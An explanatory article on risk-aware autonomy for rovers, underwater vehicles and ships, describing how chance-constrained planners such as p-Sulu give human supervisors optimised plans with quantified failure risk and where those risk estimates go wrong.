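# Risk-aware autonomy: planners that give human supervisors optimised options with quantified risk

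## What risk-aware autonomy is and what it asks of the supervisor

Risk-aware autonomy divides work between planning software and a person who supervises it. The supervisor sets the goals of a mission and the highest probability of failure they will accept. The software, called a planner, looks for the best plan within that limit and reports how likely the plan is to fail. Engineers have worked on the idea mainly for vehicles that are far away or hard to reach, such as planetary rovers, underwater robots and uncrewed ships. It replaces an older approach in which an engineer thinks through what might go wrong and writes every command in advance, and the robot carries out the commands without estimating the risk itself.

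An invented example shows what the supervisor gets. A research team wants an underwater vehicle to survey a stretch of seabed and return. The planner comes back with three routes:

| Route | Duration | Estimated risk of losing the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 hours | 0.5% |
| B | 5 hours | 2% |
| C | 4 hours | 8% |

Each route is an *option*, a complete plan listed with the resources it uses (here, hours) and its *risk estimate*, the probability of failure that the planner computes from its own model of the vehicle and the sea. If the estimates are right, a team that ran a thousand surveys on each route would expect to lose about 5 vehicles on A, 20 on B and 80 on C. Moving from A to B saves an hour and adds 1.5 percentage points of risk, while moving from B to C saves another hour and adds 6 points. If the supervisor accepts at most a 3% chance of loss, C is ruled out and a planner that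 minimises time will recommend B. If the limit is 1%, B is ruled out too and only A is left.

### Supervisors, hazards and limits

The supervisor's role is older than these planners. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, described people who set a computer's starting conditions, watch it, adjust it occasionally and receive information from it, while the computer reads the sensors and operates the machinery. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists six functions of a supervisor: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. In risk-aware autonomy, the machine does the programming and much of the planning. The person keeps the other functions, approves or changes the plan and is responsible for the outcome, but does not steer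 the vehicle directly.

A *hazard* is a condition or event that can lead to a loss. In *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) give shallow water and other vessels as examples of hazards for ships. They distinguish these from the hazardous event, such as a grounding or collision, that begins the harm. A *mitigation* is an action that makes a hazard less likely or reduces its consequences. On the seabed survey, a strong current beside a rock wall would be a hazard. Passing the wall at slack water would avoid the strongest current, while fitting a locator beacon would reduce the consequences by allowing a ship to find and recover a damaged vehicle.

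Safety engineers usually use *risk* to mean probability and severity together. US aviation rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 5.3*, define it as the "composite of predicted severity and likelihood" of a hazard's potential effect. Planning research is less consistent. *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) describes a system from MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory for supervising teams of vehicles. The paper uses *risk* to mean only the likelihood that a plan will or will not achieve its goals.

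Gezer and colleagues include severity in their risk measure. Their planner grades the outcome of a grounding or collision on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, with weights of 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256. It multiplies the probability of each level by its weight, then divides the total by 256 to give each hazardous event a score between 0 and 1. A 10% chance of a critical accident, with negligible consequences otherwise, scores 0.1 × 64/256, or 0.025. The planner then merges the scores for grounding and collision into one index and rejects any stretch of path where the index rises above 0.15. This limit is a severity-weighted score, not a 15% chance of an accident. Gezer and colleagues did not calibrate their model to accident records, so the index can rank two places on the chart by risk but doesn't measure how often ships run aground there.

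When a planner reports only a probability, the supervisor accounts for severity by setting a *risk limit*, the highest probability of failure they will allow. Technical papers call this a risk bound and express it as a chance constraint, which caps the probability that a plan violates some condition. A mission can have several limits. MIT News' *Automatic contingency planning* gives the example of a multimillion-dollar underwater robot whose operator might accept a 90% chance that it takes all its sensor readings but want a 99.9% chance that it does not hit a rock face at high speed. The limits are then 10% and 0.1%, and the hundredfold gap reflects the operator's judgement of how bad each failure would be. The three seabed routes avoid this complication because their percentages all refer to the same loss.

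### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's concept

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA centre that builds and operates robotic spacecraft, calls a close partnership of this kind Risk-aware Human-cooperative Autonomy. JPL's *Risk-Aware Human-Cooperative Planning* briefly describes a proposed project and lists the roboticist Masahiro Ono as its contact. JPL observes that in most cases people alone predict and cope with risks, while robots execute the plan they receive. It wants people and robots to share that responsibility.

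Under the proposal, operators give the machine high-level goals and bounds on risk instead of a detailed command sequence. The machine optimises its actions to reach the goals within those bounds and responds to contingencies. During the mission, it keeps the operators informed of its risk assessments and accepts new goals or bounds. On the seabed survey, a supervisor might set a risk limit of 3% and send the vehicle along route B. If the current strengthened after two hours, the planner would look for another way to finish and report the new risk. The supervisor could then leave the goals and limit unchanged, raise the limit or give up part of the survey.

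JPL expects the arrangement to reduce the operators' mental workload. It also expects humans and robots to be safer and more reliable together, because a robot that can weigh risks for itself can respond to a contingency faster, without waiting for instructions, and because each could compensate for the other's weaknesses.

The argument from speed is easy to accept for any vehicle that people cannot reach by radio in time. The argument from complementary weaknesses is less specific, because JPL does not name them. A natural reading is that a planner can compare far more routes than a person can, while a person may know things about the sea, the vehicle or the purpose of the trip that the model leaves out. The person's knowledge is useful only if they are still thinking about the mission and the stream of risk assessments helps them do so. The proposal covers human factors research as well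 as algorithms, which suggests that JPL regarded the human side as unsettled.

### From Deep Space 1 to crewless ships

The argument from speed has a history in spaceflight. In 1993 NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer spacecraft days before it was due to enter orbit. Brian Williams, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, recalls in MIT News' *MIT engineers hand "cognitive" control to underwater robots* that experts on Earth were ready to diagnose and repair the fault but could not communicate with the spacecraft. Williams later developed software that let a spacecraft diagnose and repair itself, and NASA tested it on the Deep Space 1 probe, which flew past an asteroid in 1999.

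In March 2015, Williams's group at MIT applied the approach under water, testing a planner on a glider at Scott Reef, off western Australia. Engineers supplied places to explore, time limits and conditions such as a minimum height above the seafloor, and the software chose which places to visit and in what order. When another vehicle took longer than expected in an area, the glider stayed where it was to avoid a collision.

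The same group showed users probabilities. MIT News' *Software that knows the risks* opens with the example of a driver who wants to get from Boston to upstate New York within four hours and have lunch at a particular restaurant at about 12:30. The software reports a 66% chance of meeting these requirements, and a 99% chance if the driver will eat at one o'clock or somewhere else. If a user rejects a change that the group's scheduling software proposes, it proposes another. Cheng Fang, then a graduate student in the group, described the underlying method as dividing up a "budget of risk" for the whole mission. The user states requirements, then accepts or refuses the software's proposed changes.

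In 2015 Williams and Ono also worked with colleagues at Caltech, JPL and Toulouse on an architecture for spacecraft. McGhan, Murray and colleagues, in *A Risk-Aware Architecture for Resilient Spacecraft Operations*, credit Williams's group as the pioneer of the field. Their design, the Resilient Spacecraft Executive, takes goals and an acceptable level of risk from mission control. A "deliberative" layer plans within that limit, a "habitual" layer handles familiar problems with prepared responses, and a "reflexive" layer runs the low-level controls. In their example, a rover approaches the rim of a crater only if operators tolerate enough risk; otherwise it keeps away and misses any discoveries at the bottom. When they demonstrated the planner, a risk limit of one in a hundred produced a path very near the forbidden slopes, and a limit of one in a million produced a path with a wider margin.

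Their test mission also gives an idea of how much the operators would hear from the rover. The simulated rover sets off with an area to search and a risk limit, planning from a coarse map made from orbit. It meets an obstacle that isn't on the map, drives round it and logs a minor anomaly. When a motor degrades, the rover replans. The motor then fails completely, and the rover can no longer drive without exceeding the operators' risk limit, so it stops and contacts them. McGhan and colleagues ran this mission in two simulators, with placeholder algorithms in the upper layers, and the software responded as they intended. This is a fair test of whether the layers can pass problems to one another, though it provides little evidence that the risk figures would be accurate on Mars.

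The design aims to limit contact with operators to cases where the mission is at high risk of missing its goals without help from the ground, whereas the machine in JPL's concept reports risk continuously. The difference matters because the two reasons for sharing risk conflict. A rover that handles nearly everything alone responds fast, but its operators have few chances to notice what it has missed. Bush and Wang involve the person earlier. In their earthquake-relief scenario, software tracks the risk of each part of a supply convoy's mission and may request human intervention when that risk could exceed the operator's threshold. It also sends scout vehicles ahead to where its risk map is most uncertain.

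Ingrid Bouwer Utne and others at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) have developed a related idea for ships and underwater vehicles, which they call *supervisory risk control*. "Supervisory" refers to the top layer of the ship's control software, where the system plans its mission, rather than to a human supervisor. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, by Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, distinguishes risk control by the human operator from risk control by the autonomous system, and uses the term only for the latter. A vessel may switch between the two as its circumstances and level of autonomy change.

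*Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (Johansen and Utne, 2022) describes one such system, in which a controller weighs risk against operating cost to choose the ship's machinery, control mode and speed. For *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making*, Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025) took a surface vehicle to sea in the Trondheimsfjord to follow an underwater one. The surface vehicle's planned path depended on whether the planner measured risk as expected economic loss, as risk to individuals or as the probability of a hazardous event. Whoever chooses the risk measure therefore shapes the plan before a supervisor sets any limit. In *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Utne (2025) calls that choice a continuing challenge and adds that the human supervisor needs information about the risks as well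 as the control system.

### Choosing a plan and finding what could go wrong

Somebody has to identify a hazard before a planner can quantify the risk from it. *What is System Safety?*, a training text from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, puts hazard identification first, followed by analysing, assessing and prioritising the risk. Utne and colleagues use the same order. Their analysts first go through the ship's control actions and work out what would happen if each one did not occur, came too early or too late, lasted too long or too short, or was itself unsafe. They then build the probabilistic model that runs during the voyage.

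The resulting number covers only the hazardous events and severity levels that the analyst chose, as Gezer and colleagues state of their own risk description. Their planner, for example, does not account for the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, so it may pass another vessel on the forbidden side if its risk index is low there. They acknowledge that a manoeuvre other vessels do not expect adds risk. An experienced mariner would probably object to such a route at once, despite its low risk index.

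The seabed survey can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a fishing boat set nets across route B last night, but the planner's model includes only currents, depth and battery life. The estimate for B stays at 2%, so a supervisor can compare the three percentages carefully, reasonably choose B and still lose the vehicle. If the supervisor asks the harbour office about fishing, they will learn of the nets and may come up with a plan the planner didn't list, such as taking B with a detour or waiting until the next day.

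The planner's output might therefore help with two jobs. The first is choosing among finished plans by comparing their cost and stated risk. The second is finding hazards, including ones absent from the model, and thinking of ways to mitigate them. JPL hopes people will cover the machine's weaknesses, and that depends largely on the second job.

A table of routes and percentages helps a supervisor choose a route. It could also be of some help in finding hazards, since an 8% risk on route C may lead the supervisor to ask what makes that route so dangerous. More detailed output could help more. The planner that Gezer and colleagues built stores the probabilities of grounding and collision at each point it examines. It can send the resulting map to a control centre on shore, where an operator could see which of the two contributes more to the risk at a given spot. That might well suggest a mitigation,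 though only for a hazard already in the model. A small, precise figure could also discourage a supervisor from looking for hazards, by giving the impression that somebody has already looked.

Evidence that risk estimates help people choose therefore does not show that they help people find hazards. An experimenter can show volunteers the three routes with and without the percentages, and count how often they pick the best one. Volunteers can score perfectly without considering fishing nets, because the task does not reward looking beyond the three rows. To test hazard finding, the experimenter has to leave a danger off the display, or let volunteers suggest a plan that has not been drawn up, and then record what they notice and propose.

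## How the planner finds the best plan within a risk limit

The three seabed routes were given with their durations and risks, but a planner has to build such routes from a map and a model of the vehicle. Searching only for the shortest path that avoids every obstacle works badly when the vehicle can drift, because the shortest way round a rock runs right along its edge. If the vehicle is as likely to drift left as right, it has about a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of that edge at each point where the planned path touches it.

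In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) used Sulu, an older planner that ignores uncertainty, to plan a simulated vehicle's path past two waypoints and a set of obstacles. Sulu left no margin around the obstacles, and its path had a 94.1% chance of hitting one. Adding a margin lowers that chance but lengthens the path. No margin can lower the chance to zero, because in their model an unusually large disturbance always has some small probability. The planner therefore needs a limit on how much risk it may take.

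### Minimising cost under a chance constraint

Engineers usually write the problem like this:

> minimise E[cost] subject to P(the plan breaks any constraint) ≤ Δ

E[cost] is the expected (average) cost, which can be fuel, time or distance. A constraint is a requirement such as staying out of a no-fly zone. Δ is the risk limit, and the condition on the right is the chance constraint. Here it covers the whole mission, which matters because small risks add up. A plan with an independent 1% chance of collision at each of 100 steps would fail about 63% of the time.

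It also makes the problem hard, because the chance that a path stays clear throughout depends on where the vehicle is at every step, and no formula gives that chance directly. A computer can estimate it for one plan by simulating the plan many times, but an optimiser has to compare a huge number of plans.

The p-Sulu Planner (the "p" stands for probabilistic) is the answer that Ono and Williams, both of whom appeared in the last section, worked out with Lars Blackmore. It takes four inputs:

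- a probability distribution over the vehicle's starting position and velocity, since sensors only give an estimate of them;
- a model of how the vehicle moves;
- a cost function, which must be convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that a solver moving downhill cannot get stuck in a false minimum);
- a list of goals with time windows and risk limits.

The movement model is linear with Gaussian noise:

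> x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

Here x is the vehicle's state, u is the control input, and A and B are fixed matrices. The disturbance w follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a spread the engineer supplies.

The goals can be detailed. In one example, a small personal aircraft must leave Provincetown, Massachusetts, reach a scenic area within 30 time units, stay there for 5 to 10 units, and land in Bedford by time unit 60. The passenger accepts a 1% chance of missing any of these goals, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a no-fly zone or a storm.

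Disturbances accumulate, so without correction the range of likely aircraft positions would widen during the flight. The planner assumes that a controller will keep steering the aircraft back towards the planned line, in proportion to how far it has strayed. This slows or stops the widening, so the planner can use smaller margins. Correcting a very large error could require more thrust or a sharper turn than the aircraft can deliver, so p-Sulu counts the chance of this against the same risk limit.

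### Splitting the limit among the constraints

The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities (*Boole's inequality*). The planner uses this to avoid computing the joint probability. If it gives each constraint its own small limit δ, and these limits add up to no more than Δ, a plan that meets every limit also stays within Δ.

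Each separate limit is easy to enforce. Against a single straight boundary, only the error towards that boundary matters, and this error follows an ordinary bell curve. The planner has to keep the planned path away from the boundary by a margin of

> m = σ × z(δ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the position error and z(δ) is the number of standard deviations that the error exceeds with probability δ. For δ = 0.5%, z is 2.58. The random problem has now become an ordinary one with slightly larger obstacles.

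Boole's inequality makes the planner somewhat too cautious, because it counts overlapping failures more than once. The effect is trivial if two obstacles each carry an independent 0.5% risk, since the true total is 0.9975% and the planner counts it as 1%. The excess caution disappears if the failures can never happen together. In the worst case, all the constraints fail together or not at all, and if the risk limit Δ is split equally among N constraints, the true risk is only Δ/N. Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are closer to the best case, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle doesn't usually hit another.

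*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) aims to avoid this loss in high-speed racing, where an overestimate of risk can rule out a sound overtaking manoeuvre. It estimates risk directly over the whole manoeuvre instead of relying on Boole's inequality, as many methods do.

### Risk allocation

The planner still has to decide how large each share should be. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who may take at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Instead of wasting time by keeping the same distance from the wall all the way round, a good driver goes close to it at the corner, where this shortens the path, and stays well clear on the straight, where going close would gain nothing. Choosing the shares in this way is called *risk allocation*.

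Suppose a route passes two obstacles, the position error has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the total risk limit is 1%. Each metre of margin adds a penalty of 10 at the first obstacle, where it forces a long detour, and 1 at the second.

| Share for obstacle 1 | Share for obstacle 2 | Margin 1 | Margin 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.58 m | 2.58 m | 28.3 |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 2.37 m | 3.09 m | 26.7 |
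| 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.09 m | 2.37 m | 33.3 |

All three rows stay within the same 1% risk limit. Moving most of the risk to the first obstacle shortens the margin there by 21 centimetres and lengthens the margin at the second by 51. This lowers the cost by almost 6%, because each centimetre of margin adds more to the cost at the first obstacle. The split is best when a little more risk would lower the cost by the same amount at either obstacle. Here the best split is about 0.93% and 0.07%, and its cost is less than 0.02 below that of the second row, so a roughly sensible split gives nearly all of the benefit.

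A real plan has many more than two constraints, because each wall adds one at every time step. The margin formula is convex as long as the risk limit is no more than 50%, which is rarely a restriction in practice. A standard solver can therefore choose the path and all the risk shares together.

### Obstacles and schedules

That method is enough for a vehicle that has to stay inside a region, because it must be on the correct side of every wall at once. Staying outside an obstacle is harder because the vehicle only needs to be beyond one of its sides, and the planner has to choose which one at each time step. With one rectangular obstacle and ten time steps, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The convex solver can handle any one of these, but solving them all would take too long.

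p-Sulu searches them by *branch and bound*. It fixes the choices one at a time and computes a floor for each partial set, meaning a cost that no plan making those choices can beat. If the floor is higher than the cost of the best complete plan so far, the planner drops every combination that begins with those choices. To find the floor quickly, it solves a simplified problem in which each constraint has the whole risk limit to itself. The answer is usually too risky to use, but the true plan can't be any cheaper, and in many cases the simplified problem is a linear program, which computers solve very fast.

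The planner chooses the timing of the goals in the same way. In the paper's illustration, a vehicle has to pass through region A, avoid an obstacle and finish in region B. The time limits let it reach A at step 1, 2 or 3. No path reaches A by step 1, so the planner drops that branch. If the vehicle reaches A at step 2, it can arrive at B at step 4 or step 5, and the complete plans score 10.0 and 8.0, where lower is better. Any plan that reaches A at step 3 would score at least 9.0, which is worse than 8.0, so the planner stops without working out a complete plan for that branch.

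The planner then returns a sequence of control inputs and a schedule. Under the model, the plan's risk is guaranteed to be within the limit, but the planner does not return an estimate of that risk. To find the actual failure rates, the researchers ran the finished plans through up to ten million simulations with random disturbances.

### What the simulations found

Ono and colleagues first tested the part of the planner that handles obstacles, using 100 maps, each with one randomly placed obstacle, and a risk limit of 1%. They compared it with a method that divides the risk equally and with one that replaces the probability calculation with 100 sampled disturbances, called particles.

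| Method | Average computing time | Simulated failure rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised shares, with feedback | 54.8 s | 0.96% | 0.666 |
| Optimised shares, without feedback | 25.0 s | 0.95% | 0.672 |
| Equal shares | 0.42 s | 0.022% | 0.726 |
| 100 particles | 41.7 s | 12.4% | 0.635 |

Plans with optimised risk shares used nearly all of the permitted risk, whereas plans with equal shares used about 2% of it and had objective values 8 or 9% worse. The optimised plans were better on all 100 maps but took 60 to 130 times as long to compute. The particle method found the plans with the best objective values by exceeding the risk limit, probably because an optimiser can fit its path to the particular disturbances in a small sample. More particles would help, but one problem took 4,596 seconds with 300 particles, and with 1,000 the computer ran out of memory.

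On the course where Sulu's plan had a 94.1% chance of a collision, p-Sulu made plans with risk limits of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The simulated failure rates were 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095%, each close to its limit. The simulations used the same noise model as the planner, so they test the planner's mathematics but not whether the noise model is accurate.

The risk matched the limit less closely when the team planned three flights by personal aircraft from Provincetown to Bedford, with a 0.01% limit on entering a no-fly zone. Sulu's plans entered one in 23 to 37% of simulated flights, and p-Sulu's in 0.0026 to 0.0028%. A supervisor who read the limit as an estimate of the risk would have been almost right on the obstacle course but would have overestimated it nearly fourfold here. The safer plans had cost-function values 11.5 to 13.6% higher than Sulu's, and took between 1 and 6.5 minutes to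 compute instead of 2 to 5 seconds.

The researchers also planned the final approach of a Japanese cargo spacecraft, the HTV, to the International Space Station. They limited the risks of leaving the safe approach zone and of missing any of the goals to 0.5% each. p-Sulu's plan had simulated failure rates of 0.24% and 0.29%, respectively. Its total change in velocity, a measure of fuel use, was 7.32 metres per second. A conventional plan down the middle of the safe zone needed 8.73 metres per second and had failure rates below one in a million.

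The saving is 11.9 kg of fuel for a 16,500 kg vehicle. A mission controller might not accept a 1-in-400 chance of leaving the safe zone beside a crewed station for that saving. The planner accepts it because its calculation does not penalise risk below the limit. If someone sets a limit of 0.5% as an outer boundary and hopes for much less risk, the planner is still likely to use a good part of that 0.5%.

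The method's computing time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles, and the researchers tested no more than three in that comparison. The planner also checks constraints only at separate time steps, so a path that is safe at two consecutive steps can still cut across the corner of an obstacle between them.

### Later planners

Later work has tackled some of these problems, but equal shares are still common. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) confirmed that equal shares waste risk. The true risk was far below the allocated risk, and adjusting the shares iteratively closed the gap without worsening the objective value. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) still fixes equal shares, noting only that a two-step method could optimise them. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization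 Remainder Bounds* (2026) explains that equal shares, though conservative, remove one decision variable per time step and keep the problem convex. Given the difference between 0.42 and 54.8 seconds in the older tests, that trade-off is understandable for a robot that has to replan as it moves. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) instead has the controller choose the shares while the system is running.

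Boole's inequality remains the usual starting point. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) applies it to a branching tree of possible futures. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) combines it with equal shares of the risk limit, and deals with corner-cutting by adding a condition that keeps the chance constraint satisfied along the whole segment between two steps.

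*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) describes a different approach for vehicles whose dynamics are not well modelled. The method plans with a simple nominal model and a single error threshold, which it sets from observed errors using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. It enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal by that threshold, and any suitable planner can then find a path. Because the margin is the same everywhere, the method gives up the efficiency gained from risk allocation, but it needs less knowledge of the vehicle.

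Chance-constrained planning has also run on hardware. *Toward system level autonomy for planetary subglacial access missions* (Daddi, 2024) describes a planner for EELS, a snake-like robot that JPL is developing to explore the icy vents of Saturn's moon Enceladus. The robot can move, or stop and scan its surroundings. Scanning takes time but gives the robot a more precise estimate of its position, which can let it take a shorter path past an obstacle. In simulation, lowering the risk tolerance produced paths farther from the obstacle, with more scans. In eight laboratory runs, too few to give a failure rate, the robot hit an obstacle in three of the five runs without the planner and reached the goal in all three runs with it.

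Stopping to scan is a mitigation in the sense used in the last section, and the planner itself chose when to do it. It could do this because an engineer had already put scanning on its list of possible actions.

### Other ways to weigh risk

A planner can also work without a risk limit by adding a penalty for failure to the quantity it minimises. Ono and colleagues tried this on 100 maps with a randomly placed obstacle, using a simpler model of the vehicle.

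| Penalty for failure | Average path length | Lowest failure rate | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.6% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 1.57 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 12.15% |

With a penalty of 1, the planner chose to drive straight through the obstacle rather than go round it. At 10, the plan was sometimes moderately cautious and sometimes certain to crash, depending on where the obstacle lay. A supervisor who wants to keep the risk below 1% can't tell in advance which penalty will do it. Penalties do have an advantage, because they fix how much a plan must save to justify a given increase in risk. In the HTV example, a large enough penalty would have made the planner forgo the 12 kg fuel saving. Ono and colleagues accept that penalties suit people who care mainly about the consequences of failure, and recommend chance constraints to those who want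 a firm bound on its probability.

Other criteria depend on the whole range of outcomes instead of a single failure event. For example, plan X might always take 6 hours, while plan Y has a 90% chance of taking 4 hours and a 10% chance of taking 20 hours.

| Criterion | Plan X | Plan Y | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 6 | 5.6 | Y |
| Average of time squared | 36 | 54.4 | X |
| Value at risk, worst 20% | 6 | 4 | Y |
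| Conditional value at risk, worst 20% | 6 | 12 | X |

Squaring the time is a simple form of *expected utility*. The planner converts each outcome into a number that reflects how bad it is for the decision-maker, then averages those numbers. Squaring makes a 20-hour mission count 25 times as much as a 4-hour one, which expresses an aversion to risk. In *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning*, Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello (2022) propose using expected utility in planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. They observe that existing planners of this type are neutral towards risk, and that people with a great deal to lose seldom are. However, somebody has to supply the utility function, and most supervisors would probably find it easier to name a percentage.

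*Value at risk* is the shortest mission time among the worst cases, here the worst 20%. Plan Y takes 4 hours in half of those cases and 20 hours in the other half, so its value at risk is 4 hours. *Conditional value at risk* is the average over the same cases, which is 12 hours. If the 20-hour missions took 200 hours instead, value at risk would still be 4, but conditional value at risk would rise to 102. A chance constraint also ignores how far a mission exceeds the time limit, so a rule that allows at most a 15% chance of exceeding 8 hours accepts plan Y whether those missions take 20 hours or 200.

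*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) places all of these criteria between two older traditions, one that considers only the average outcome and one that prepares for the worst case. Worst-case planning has worked very well in aerospace, but it needs a reliable upper bound on the disturbances. Wang and Chapman conclude that the most useful definition of risk depends on the application. When a vehicle is either lost or not lost, the probability of loss captures most of what matters. When delays or damage vary widely in size, conditional value at risk seems the better choice.

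A planner can also draw up several plans, simulate each one, and leave the choice of criterion until the end. *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots* (Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues, 2024) does this for an underwater robot inspecting storage tanks. A fast planner used a crude map and a randomly chosen attitude to risk, which the researchers varied to get five different plans. They then ran each plan repeatedly in a more detailed simulator with random currents and visibility, and compared the plans by average mission time, its variance and its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the time was.

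The shortest plan took 293 seconds on average, with a variance of 1.92. Another took 294 seconds, with a variance of 0.02 and much lower entropy, and the researchers judged it arguably the safest. The method is sensible because the simulator includes currents and sensor noise that the fast planner leaves out, but this result is less persuasive. If the variance is in seconds squared, the shortest plan's times typically varied by only about 1.4 seconds in a mission of nearly five minutes. A stronger reason to avoid a short route is that it may pass through a narrow gap between tanks, and the three measures of mission time don't reflect the chance of a collision there.

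### From one plan to a set of options

A planner that accepts a risk limit produces one plan. The simplest way to get a table like the one for the seabed survey is to solve the same problem again with different limits. Ono and colleagues did this for a vehicle crossing a room with a narrow passage on one side of an obstacle and a longer way round on the other.

| Risk limit | Route | Cost | Computing time |
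|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Through the passage | 1.21 | 35.1 s |
| 1% | Round the obstacle | 3.64 | 84.5 s |
| 0.1% | Round the obstacle | 3.84 | 13.3 s |

Comparing the rows shows the supervisor how much each stricter limit adds to the cost. Tightening the limit from 10% to 1% triples the cost, because the planner has to abandon the passage. Tightening it again to 0.1% adds only another 5%, because the vehicle is already taking the long way and just needs a wider margin. Most people who had accepted the 1% plan would accept that increase for a limit ten times stricter. Solving for a few limits between 1% and 10% would show the limit below which the passage is too risky.

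If the planner finds the best plan for each of enough risk limits, the plans trace out the *Pareto front*, the set of plans that no other plan beats on one measure without being worse on the other. All three seabed routes could lie on such a front. A seven-hour route with a 3% risk could not, because route A is both faster and safer. *Optimality and robustness in path-planning under initial uncertainty* (2021) traces a front for average against worst-case performance by minimising one while varying a cap on the other. It suggests that a practitioner could use the result to find the compromise they want.

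Two planners from July 2026 build the front more directly. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) lets the user either cap every cost except one or ask for an approximation of the whole front. Vielmetti, Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning in Stochastic Environments*, drop the preset limit, arguing that it can hide useful trade-offs between safety and performance. Their planner also handles vehicles with non-linear dynamics, noise that doesn't follow a bell curve and surroundings that react to the vehicle, none of which p-Sulu's model allows.

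It grows a tree of partial plans. At each step, it picks a partial plan at random, extends it with a random manoeuvre and estimates the new plan's expected cost and probability of failure. It then groups plans that leave the vehicle in a similar range of situations. Within each group, it deletes any plan that is worse than another on both cost and risk, and keeps only the lowest-cost plan in each one-percentage-point band of risk. Without this pruning, the tree would soon grow too large to manage.

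The researchers tested the planner on a vehicle crossing an area with eight pursuers that might start to chase it. They used 30 random layouts and allowed two minutes of computing on a laptop for each. They scored each set of plans by the share of all possible combinations of cost and risk that it beat. The pruned search scored 0.759 and kept an average of 966 partial plans, compared with 0.714 and 529,381 for the unpruned search. When they checked the chosen plans with sixteen times as many simulated runs, the pruned search's score was almost unchanged at 0.757.

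This is a convenient way to give a full menu of options to a supervisor who thinks about risk in large percentages, but it is less suited to very small risks. The planner estimated each probability from 256 simulated runs, so the smallest nonzero risk it could register was 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. It could not have distinguished a plan with a 0.1% chance of failure from one with a 0.001% chance. p-Sulu's margin formula can easily make that distinction for the simpler vehicles p-Sulu can handle.

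## Where the risk number comes from and when it is wrong

The planner computes the probability of losing a vehicle from a model, because nobody can observe it directly. The model contains a map, equations for how the vehicle moves, figures for currents and sensor errors, and a list of the events that count as failure. The 0.5% risk on route A of the seabed survey therefore means 0.5% if the model is right. Running a million simulations instead of 256 makes the figure more precise but doesn't correct errors in the model, because every run uses the same map and the same currents.

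### Wrong parameters

A model can include the right hazard and still underestimate it. Engineers used extensive experiments on Earth to predict how much NASA's Curiosity rover would slip on Mars. According to NASA JPL's *Risk-Aware Machine Learning for Resilient Space Exploration*, the model predicted 10–20% slip on gently sloping sand, but the rover repeatedly slipped far more, by up to 80%. If the wheels turn far enough to cover 10 metres, the rover advances 8 metres at 20% slip and only 2 metres at 80%. The rover risked burying its wheels and getting stuck.

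Curiosity drives slowly, so its operators had time to adapt. A faster rover with a longer communication delay would have to correct its own model. According to NASA JPL, machine learning was not ready for this because it usually needs too much data for a rover that has to adapt quickly, and because a rover that changes its own model may take risks that nobody on the ground could check in advance.

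Errors like this matter most when the stated risk is very small. Under the margin formula from the last section, a vehicle stays 2.58 standard deviations from an obstacle for a 0.5% risk, and 4.75 for a risk of one in a million. The table shows the true risk at those two distances if the engineers have misjudged the vehicle's position errors.

| Actual position errors | True risk when the planner reports 0.5% | True risk when the planner reports 0.0001% |
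|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 0.5% | 0.0001% |
| Always 1.5 times larger | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| Three times larger, but only 1% of the time | 0.7% | 0.06% |

If the errors are always 1.5 times larger, the 0.5% risk rises about ninefold and the one-in-a-million risk rises more than 700-fold. Occasional large errors, perhaps from sudden gusts, hardly change the 0.5% risk but multiply the one-in-a-million risk by more than 500. A supervisor should therefore be wary of a one-in-a-million figure unless the engineers have good evidence about large disturbances, which are rare and so seldom observed.

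### Wrong structure

With the occasional gusts, the fault is in the model's structure, because a single bell curve no longer describes the errors. Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2020), in *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning*, object to two other structural assumptions. Planners usually treat collision with an obstacle as the only risk, and they add up the risks along a path as if each depended only on where the robot is.

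The motivating case is the Crandall Canyon mine disaster of 2007, when rescuers lowered a robot through a borehole to search for victims. It failed in all four runs. The lowering system broke down, something blocked the borehole, water and drilling foam degraded the sensors, and the tether tangled and snapped. A planner that calculated only the chance of hitting a mapped obstacle would have left most of these problems out of its risk estimate.

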